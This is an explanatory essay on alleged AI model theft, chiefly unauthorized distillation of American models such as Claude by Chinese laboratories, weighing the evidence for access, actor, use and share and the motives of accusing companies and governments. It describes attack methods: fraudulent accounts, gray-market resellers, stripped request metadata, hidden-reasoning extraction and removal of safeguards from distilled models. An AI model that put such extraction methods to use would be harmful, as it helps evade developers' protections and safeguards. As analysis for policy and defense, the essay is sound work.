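# Why AI companies and governments allege, deny or conceal model theft, and how to weigh such claims

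## What model theft means and who can see the evidence

Model theft means copying an AI model's files, or taking the secrets of how it was trained, without the developer's permission. Several American companies and the US government also use the term for training a rival model on the original's answers, though whether that is theft is disputed.

Victims do not always react in proportion to what they lost. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publicly accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities from the answers of its commercial service, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made no public complaint when it lost confidential material. Early in 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging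 systems and took details of its technology from a staff forum. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Two unnamed people described the break-in to the New York Times, whose July 2024 report appears in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). By their account, the executives believed that the hacker was a private individual and saw no need for an announcement because no customer or partner data had been stolen.

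### What a thief can take

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model responds well. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, but running a finished one costs far less, and anyone who has the weights can run it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that they can also run it without the safeguards that the developer applies to its commercial version. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes their models open-weight. If a developer keeps the weights to itself, the model is closed, and weight theft means copying those weights without permission, whether by intrusion or through an insider.

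Training secrets are the know-how behind the weights, including the code, the mix of data, the design of the chips and data centers, and records of failed experiments. An employee can take these out on a drive or remember them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A rival who obtains such secrets still has to pay for a training run, so the gain is smaller than with stolen weights and harder to measure. The 2023 OpenAI breach falls into this category because the hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

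### How distillation works

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer of the student writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher, collects and filters the answers, and then trains the student to produce similar ones. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the method in 2015 in a form where the student learns from the teacher's full table of probabilities over possible answers. An outside customer of a commercial model usually gets only the finished text. In that case the student's training minimizes

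L(θ) = − Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to that token. The sum runs over every token in the collected answers, and the loss falls as the student gives the teacher's wording a higher probability. The formula does not include the teacher's weights.

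Developers can use a teacher model for more than imitation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide and, in other prompts, to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer step by step. The grades can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. The written reasoning provides training data on how to reach a result as well as on the result.

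The student therefore learns the teacher's behavior on the kinds of task that the prompts covered. Its size and design can differ from the teacher's, and Business Standard notes that its developer never accesses the teacher's weights or source code. Abilities that no prompt called on may not transfer at all. Whether safeguards transfer is disputed. Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately remove them, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*. It is plausible that safeguards are lost, because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals or its developer adds them later. But Anthropic's post includes no test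 of a distilled model to show how often this happens.

### Why the word "theft" is in dispute

The dispute is about distilling a model without its developer's permission; no party objects to distillation itself. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI and the US government's fullest accusation, calls the technique legitimate and useful. American developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The agencies allege that buyers there went through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations". The neutral name for distilling a model without permission is unauthorized distillation; accusers also call it "adversarial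 distillation" or a "distillation attack".

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes Google describing distillation as effectively a form of intellectual property theft. The argument is that the distiller spends little to get what the developer spent a great deal to create. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported. His phrase implies that some distillation is not IP theft, but it does not define the line.

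One argument against calling distillation theft is that no copy of the weights changes hands. The developer still has its model, and the distiller has only answers, which the service exists to provide. China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral and widely used technique and said that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Critics also point to the accusers' own record. Computer Weekly noted that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a group of copyright suits in New York. That history weakens the accusers' moral standing, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fake. A breach of terms is the easiest part of the charge to establish. It is still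 unclear whether courts will treat the rest as an intellectual property violation, a security offense or merely aggressive competition.

### Four claims inside one allegation

The accusation "They stole our model and built theirs from it" contains four claims: somebody extracted the model's outputs or copied its files (access), a particular company or state did it (actor), the material went into training a particular rival model (use), and the material accounts for some stated part of what that rival model can do (share). Each claim needs its own evidence, and different people hold the evidence for each.

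| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Request logs and account records; for weights, records of file access and outgoing traffic | The victim, and any cloud provider or reseller in between |
| Actor | Network addresses, payment trails, request metadata, intercepted messages | The victim in part; intelligence agencies; the accused |
| Use | Training data and training logs | The accused; the public model may carry traces |
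| Share | Matched training runs with and without the material | The accused, if anyone has made such runs |

A victim of distillation has its strongest evidence on the question of access. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the warning signs listed by the US agencies include accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user, new subscriptions that hit their usage limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in concert. Anthropic described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. But someone has to separate suspicious traffic from the rest, and eSecurity Planet cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals. One reseller network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated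 customers' requests. A published count of exchanges therefore depends on how the traffic was sorted, which only the victim can check. A victim of weight theft may have weaker evidence of access, because a careful intruder can avoid or erase the records and the original file stays in place.

Naming the actor is harder, since resellers exist partly to hide who the customer is. Operators also strip identifying details from their requests, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said that it still traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. That is strong evidence if accurately described, but Anthropic published only the kinds of evidence it had, not the records, so readers have to trust its matching. Intelligence agencies may be able to see the customer's end of the connection, but they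 seldom show what they saw. Whether a state was involved is a separate question. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

A company's logs show that its model's answers were sent out, but not what the recipient did with them on its own computers. Besides training on the answers, a company can query a rival's model to compare it with its own or to write software. In their advisory, the agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development as well as for distillation. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June 2026, says it does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary ones, Business Standard reports. Alibaba's training records could settle the question, but outsiders do not have them. Outsiders can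 run provenance tests on the released model. These are technical checks of whether one model derives from another or learned from its outputs.

Government statements about use can be very specific without giving readers a way to check them. The advisory lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. An imprecise end date would explain the mismatch, and the mismatch does not refute the accusation. But the passage reproduces no log or record that would let a reader work out the correct dates.

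The evidence for share, meaning how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress came from distillation, is the weakest of all, though the political argument often depends on it. Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributed "much of" China's apparent progress to it, after an inquiry that included classified briefings and produced a classified annex. None of these phrases is a measurement, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observed that the disclosures from the agencies and Anthropic do not quantify the role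 of distillation in China's AI sector. Anthropic's later counts cover different periods, such as more than 151 million exchanges over three months for Alibaba and more than 12.1 million over 14 days for DeepSeek, so they are not a reliable way to rank the laboratories.

The number of exchanges cannot show how much extracted text contributed to a model. Anthropic's February post attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, a generous assumption for many tasks, the total would be about 300 million tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the extracted text would equal about 0.002 percent of that amount. Even that little text can matter if it is used late in training to teach a model how to reason or use tools. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that some 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, turned much smaller open models into strong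 reasoners. The direct way to measure the contribution of the extracted material would be to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. Only the accused company has everything needed to do this, and it has little reason to spend the money.

### Weights known to have left a developer

Two leaks of weights are well established, and neither was a break-in by a rival. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed within days that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

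In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, and the public knows about the leak because the leaker posted the weights openly. A thief who keeps the file on a private server leaves nothing for the public to find, so the list of confirmed leaks overrepresents public postings, which an intelligence service would never make.

No confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026. Reuters similarly reported, in a story that survives in French translation as Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that reports of distillation are numerous but few cases of stolen weights are known. News coverage would look the same if no such theft had occurred, if a victim had kept quiet, or if a victim had never noticed.

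A capable state may be able to steal a company's model. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organization. According to ProtoThema, security at that level can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify it. Even if the report is accurate, it shows that the companies are vulnerable, not that anyone has stolen their models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. Alper reported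 that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

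## Why a company accuses a rival

A company that catches a rival distilling its model can ban the accounts and repair its defenses without telling anybody. Publishing an accusation is a separate decision, with benefits and drawbacks that vary by company. This is part of the reason OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave such different accounts of similar events in 2026.

### What the accuser gains

The clearest gain from an accusation is support for a policy the company favors. Anthropic has consistently backed US export controls on advanced chips, and CyberScoop pointed out that it argued for them again alongside the accusations in its February 23 post. Anthropic argued that much of the Chinese laboratories' fast progress came from American models, so observers were wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls had failed. It added that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips,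 so the attacks were another reason to restrict them.

That last step is doubtful. The teacher model runs in American companies' data centers, so collecting its answers uses those companies' computing power. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper that urges strong action against Chinese distillers, lists this as a benefit to the distillers because it spares their own limited supply of chips. The distillers still need chips to train on the answers they collect, but a reader could accept all of Anthropic's findings and favor stricter checks on customers while leaving the chip rules as they are.

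The companies' lobbying led to government action. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had framed distillation as a national security threat and pushed the government to address it, and that Trump officials then threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillers.

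A company can also use an accusation to explain a cheaper rival's success without conceding that the rival has better engineers. DeepSeek reported low training costs and modest hardware for R1, which it released in January 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that the model had learned partly from ChatGPT. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from another Washington think tank, presents that allegation as contradicting DeepSeek's account.

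The issue came up again when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16, 2026. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for programming the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 also costs less than Anthropic's Fable model, whose price Fortune (2026) put at $50 for the same amount of output. Customers and investors will judge Fable's price differently depending on whether they believe Moonshot reached similar quality by copying or by finding a cheaper method.

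Some commentators have accepted the copying explanation on thin evidence. Just Security, a law and policy site, concluded after the February disclosures that it was "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The disclosures gave counts of prompts and exchanges, but no measure of what the exchanges added to any model.

Publishing an accusation may also help a developer prepare a lawsuit, since a dated account shows that the developer objected and that the accused company had notice. It may worry the rival's investors too. Fortune noted that MiniMax had gone public in Hong Kong in January, a month before Anthropic named it, and that Moonshot is reportedly preparing to list there. There is no published evidence that an accuser was trying to disrupt a share sale.

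Public naming has a poor record as a deterrent. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates to September 10, describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including all three. The July count for DeepSeek averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 150,000 in total in the February disclosure. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Anthropic's figures give no evidence that naming the companies made them stop.

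### What an accusation costs

When a company publishes a count of a rival's fraudulent traffic, it also admits how much got past its own defenses. Anthropic did this when it reported that Alibaba's traffic had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

If a company explains exactly how it recognized an account, the accused and other operators can learn which habits to avoid. This is a legitimate reason to publish conclusions without the logs behind them. A company whose logs don't fully support its conclusions could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is true.

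Detection depends on watching customers, and the September report shows how much a developer can see. Anthropic described camera footage of a surveillance target, which a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military had uploaded to what they thought was Kimi. It also described working login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic said it received this material because Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. An ordinary business customer might still wonder who reads its requests. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access. Some cloud providers sell privacy as a feature, and CNAS quotes Amazon's promise not to share users' inputs and outputs with the developers of the models it hosts.

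Some companies risk more retaliation from China than others. Anthropic does not sell Claude there, so Beijing has little of its business to punish. Google's parent company earns money from Chinese advertisers, and China opened an antitrust investigation of Google in February 2025, as new American tariffs took effect. A year later, Google was the only one of the three companies that did not name a culprit. It may have been cautious about China, or it may not have known who was responsible.

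A company that accuses a rival also risks ridicule. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* introduced the two companies' complaints about data theft with "yes, you read that right", a reference to how they had gathered their own training data.

### The accusations of February, June and September

The News reproduced passages from the letter OpenAI sent to the House Select Committee on China on February 12. In them, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, using outside routing services that masked where requests came from. It added that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. These statements describe how the accounts gained access and who was involved, and they assert that the outputs were used, but readers can check very little of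 this. CNAS's review of the evidence cites counts from Anthropic and Google but none from OpenAI.

OpenAI also used the letter to warn about China's rapid expansion of electricity supply and to report that ChatGPT was growing by around ten percent a month, according to The Decoder. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cites the letter in testimony to the same committee under the subject "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The accusation seems to have been part of a broader case for government backing of American AI companies, which would benefit OpenAI.

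Google's report, also from February, described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge but did not name them. The report is therefore evidence only of access, and it gives a government nobody to sanction. Mahmood nevertheless later told the committee that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. CNAS states that Google did not explicitly identify particular actors, but later in the same paper lists Google among the companies whose reports attribute campaigns to "particular Chinese entities with high confidence".

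Anthropic's post of February 23 was the most detailed of the three. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent. The post's main evidence concerned access to Claude and who was behind it. Anthropic had the most evidence of how the exchanges were used in MiniMax's case, because it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That fits a company collecting training data from the best available model, though a company that only wanted the best programming tool might switch just as quickly. Besides export controls, Anthropic asked for a coordinated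 response from the industry, cloud providers and policymakers.

Adding the three companies' exchanges together can mislead. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It argues that, even divided among three companies, this is orders of magnitude more than the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert's range implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long programming sessions. At that length, MiniMax's exchanges would hold about 19 to 51 times as much text as the R1 examples. DeepSeek's would hold only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than its own R1 examples, so CNAS's comparison does not hold for DeepSeek.

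Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter of June 24 that described about 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. The numbers are again relevant to whether access took place, and the company's name to who was responsible. A measure like the House bill depends on such naming, because the government can only punish a distiller that somebody has identified. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the campaign was still running in June and the counts may cover different periods.

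The September report also contained a new kind of evidence. A developer's logs don't normally show what customers do with the answers they receive. But Anthropic wrote that several of the accused laboratories had used Claude to build and run their training systems, which would leave a record in Anthropic's own logs. SenseTime, for example, was said to have had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also named three Alibaba models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that it said had gained abilities from Claude. If its description is accurate, Anthropic now has much better evidence than it offered in February that the laboratories used Claude's answers for training. But it still published only descriptions and a few indicators, not the records themselves.

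The totals in that report mix different activities. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, which used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. Moonshot had Claude answer its paying customers and kept at least some of the answers for training. Although Anthropic presents the totals as the scale of "distillation attacks", not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Anthropic said it published the report to help other developers recognize similar patterns and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of the threat.

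### The argument from timing

In January 2026 the US government eased its restrictions on exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made their disclosures in February. The argument from timing is that the companies were trying to reverse the decision, so readers should distrust what they published.

The first half of the argument has some force against Anthropic, whose post openly argued for chip controls. It is weaker against OpenAI, which had publicly said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI also began raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. OpenAI had another occasion to raise it in February 2026, when, FDD noted, DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model and observers expected many Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year. Google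 named no Chinese company, which does not fit well with a campaign for controls on China.

The US government is also usually close to some relevant decision. The House committee voted on its distillation bill on April 22, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day. An accusation in March would have looked like preparation for the vote, and one in May would have looked like an attempt to hurry the bill along. Because almost any date would look suspicious, the timing of an accusation is weak evidence even of the accuser's motive.

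Even if Anthropic did hold its findings until they could do the most to tighten the chip rules, the February date doesn't help show whether its logs were genuine or invented. A company with that aim would have been about equally likely to publish then in either case. Inventing the logs would also have been risky, because Anthropic wrote that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and any of those partners could have contradicted it. Their silence is only limited evidence that the logs were genuine, however, because they may share Anthropic's interests.

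A motive can still affect which facts a company selects and how it words them. Anthropic could choose which campaigns to describe and whether to give one total for three companies. It also chose to write that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models, a claim that nobody can confirm from logs. Readers who are suspicious of the timing have more reason to doubt that claim than to doubt the account records.

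### Why publish what companies already share in private

The companies have a private channel for this information. According to Claw Times, Bloomberg reported on April 6 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging data on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed it took part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

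Members can use the channel to recognize the same operators on each other's services, but not to change a chip rule or open a criminal investigation. It is also limited as a way to detect distillation. CNAS points out that legal and privacy requirements restrict what developers may tell each other about live traffic, and that a distiller who spreads requests over several cloud hosts leaves each host with only a fragment of the traffic. Only lawmakers can loosen those restrictions, and publishing an accusation puts pressure on them to do so.

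Some of the people harmed are also outside the Forum. Anthropic's September report describes resellers who opened accounts with stolen credit cards and legitimate companies' access keys. It also states that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude, some of which contained names, email addresses and company data. Those users could hardly have learned this from a confidential exchange between American developers. Informing the people harmed is a good reason to publish the facts, whatever one's view of export controls.

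On the same day as Anthropic's February post, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), that explains the common methods without naming any company. It cautions that each method also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, named three companies that day and claimed high confidence. The two publications don't contradict each other, since Anthropic had account data that a general brief would leave out. But the brief was enough to alert other developers to the problem, and the names were most useful to governments, courts and investors.

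### OpenAI's report on Moonshot

OpenAI's response to Kimi K3 suggests that companies don't always accuse a rival when they would benefit from it. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim. OpenAI could have backed the government at little risk to itself. But on July 22, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called K3 "pretty good" and thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models.

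OpenAI made a narrow accusation on September 30. It said it had detected attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working a model produces before it answers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at low volume on July 1, reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and ended by July 28. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* adds that OpenAI eventually found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of them to Moonshot and was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group.

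That caution was sensible, because similar requests can come from unrelated people. In early July, outside security researchers were testing a related weakness in the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a paper published in August. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" distillation and said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say which models were targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI's report is therefore evidence that people attempted access and, for part of the activity, of who they were. It does not establish whether the outputs were used to train a model or how much they contributed to it.

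Moonshot released K3 on July 16, eight days before the activity peaked, so the requests of July 24 and 25 cannot have helped train the released version. The small amount of activity in the first half of July came very late in the model's development. Moonshot may have run earlier campaigns that OpenAI did not detect, or it may have been collecting material for a later model. Business Today nevertheless wrote that the allegations raise the possibility that OpenAI's models helped train K3.

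Other coverage also dropped the qualifications. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) summarized the report as an accusation that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models. A company that publishes a careful attribution can thus gain much of the political benefit of a bold one, and can still point to its original qualifications if the evidence later proves weak.

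### Would China be 18 months behind?

An unnamed source close to Anthropic said that without distillation, China would be more than 18 months behind the United States instead of six to nine. If that is right, distillation has cut China's lag by at least nine to twelve months, or at least half.

Such a figure would require matched training runs, with and without the distilled answers, and nobody has published any. CNAS considers distillation a serious threat and thinks the existing evidence is enough to act on, but it concedes that those runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that the extracted answers are scattered across several American hosts.

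Comparing finished models does not settle whether one was distilled from another. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and software engineering than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to use scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for.

The estimate also depends on what the laboratories would have done without distillation. They might have generated more data with their own models, learned from open-weight ones, or paid experts to write examples. CNAS takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written training data as a sign of dependence on distillation, but the industry may be small because distillation is cheaper. In that case, it would grow if American companies cut off access, and the delay might be shorter than a simple subtraction suggests.

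K3 has not settled how much Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that the model challenges the perception that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the story but "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He noted that K3's preliminary score on an index combining many benchmarks fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. That is weak evidence against a sudden gain from distillation in 2026, but little can be inferred about distillation's total contribution, since earlier distillation may already have raised the trend.

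The claim that distillation helps at all has better support. Anthropic reported that in its own research distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, although it gave no figures. CNAS argues that competent companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large operations if they didn't help. In thezvi's view, though, Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little. So the 18-month figure is probably right in direction, but its size is a guess by an anonymous source with an interest in a large number.

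### The critics' case and the companies' defense

Critics argue that American companies are presenting an ordinary industry practice as a foreign crime. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as an industry standard and distilling closed commercial models as a long-standing gray area. The Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo models partly by distilling closed ones. The article adds that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models, so American companies also copy Chinese work, though in this case the developers had published the weights.

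The critics' best example comes from Elon Musk. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he acknowledged at the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Mahmood lists xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks. If xAI broke OpenAI's terms, its distillation was also unauthorized, regardless of the company's nationality.

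The companies reply that scale and deception separate the Chinese campaigns from ordinary practice. In its September report, Anthropic reserved "illicit" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, and wrote that fraud typically makes them possible. This definition conveniently excludes most of what American laboratories admit to, but there is a real difference between opening thousands of accounts under false identities and training a small model on outputs bought under one's own name. Whether xAI hid its distillation is therefore more relevant to the distinction than the fact that it distilled.

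Accusers also have an economic defense. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* argues that American companies have to recover billions in training costs from their customers, while distillers save on development and can undercut them or give their models away. CNAS similarly argues that letting a competitor catch up costs a developer more than the competitor's requests bring in. If this is right, a company whose model's abilities really had been copied would have a strong reason to complain loudly, so one would expect a commercial interest behind true accusations as well as false ones.

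The defense justifies the companies' complaints better than it justifies the remedies they want. Semafor reported that Brockman told reporters the public was right to care about the issue, but that solving it was ultimately "a technical question". OpenAI already uses machine learning and human review against distillation. How much sanctions or chip controls would add to these measures depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese models, the part of the accusation with the least evidence.

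## Why a government accuses a foreign lab, or holds back

Companies can ask for sanctions and chip controls, but only a government can impose them. A government may also know more than companies, because it can intercept messages, recruit informants and trace hardware shipments. Between April and September 2026, US officials repeatedly and publicly accused Chinese AI developers of distillation while preparing for high-level talks with Beijing.

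### What a government gains

An accusation can help a government defend its existing policies. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, writes that the American effort to stay ahead rests on limited access to closed American models and export controls on advanced chips. A strong Chinese model makes both restrictions look ineffective. If officials can show that its developer cheated, they can argue for stricter enforcement instead of explaining why the policy failed. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of evading both restrictions by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and obtaining restricted Nvidia servers.

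Officials may also accuse a lab publicly because they need help from abroad. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios claimed Moonshot had used similar hardware in Thailand. American officials cannot search a Thai data center on their own authority, and a public accusation pressures the Thai government to investigate. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI likewise called for sharing information with allied nations.

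A government can use an accusation as leverage in negotiations. In August 2015, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. The following month, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye later counted far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, but said the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking shortly before the decline began. Those indictments may have contributed to it, and changes inside China, including a reorganization of its military, may have too.

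Public warnings also help potential victims protect themselves. Cloud hosts, resellers and smaller developers don't have Anthropic's logs, but they can use a published list of warning signs whether or not anyone is punished. The agencies also had a competitive aim. Help Net Security reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to act against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". CISA, whose main job is defending computer networks, was presenting the size of America's lead as a security matter.

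### What it risks

A detailed accusation can reveal the government's sources. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access. Officials could have learned this from a Moonshot employee, a reseller, intercepted messages or an American company's logs. If he had described the platform's design, Moonshot could have identified the source and cut it off.

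Officials, like companies, can also use secrecy to hide weak evidence, but withheld evidence sometimes turns out to be strong. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for the destructive hack of Sony Pictures and said it could not share all its evidence, to protect sensitive sources and methods. Several private researchers doubted the finding, but in 2018 the Justice Department published a 179-page criminal complaint that traced the attack through email and social media accounts to a North Korean programmer. In February 2003, Colin Powell, then the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. A government that gets one prominent case wrong will find it harder to persuade people the next time.

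An accusation also leads people to expect the government to act. If a minister says that a foreign company stole valuable technology and nothing follows, other companies may conclude that they can do the same. If the government does impose sanctions, the accused country can retaliate against businesses that had no part in the dispute. Chinese officials, for example, can obstruct American firms that sell or manufacture in China.

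### Weighing blame against tolerance

Benjamin Edwards, Alexander Furnas, Stephanie Forrest and Robert Axelrod modeled cyberattack and blame as a game between an attacker and a victim in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (PNAS, 2017). The attacker decides whether to attack. If it does, the victim decides whether to blame it publicly or tolerate the attack. The attacker is vulnerable to blame if the victim can convincingly pin the attack on it and has a workable way to punish it. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, but the victim may not.

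Blaming a vulnerable attacker leaves the victim better off than keeping quiet. Blaming an invulnerable one leaves it worse off, because it has made a charge that it can't prove or can't act on. Suppose that the victim gains G in the first case and loses L in the second, each compared with tolerating the attack, and that it puts the probability that the attacker is vulnerable at p. In this simplified notation, it should assign blame when

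pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

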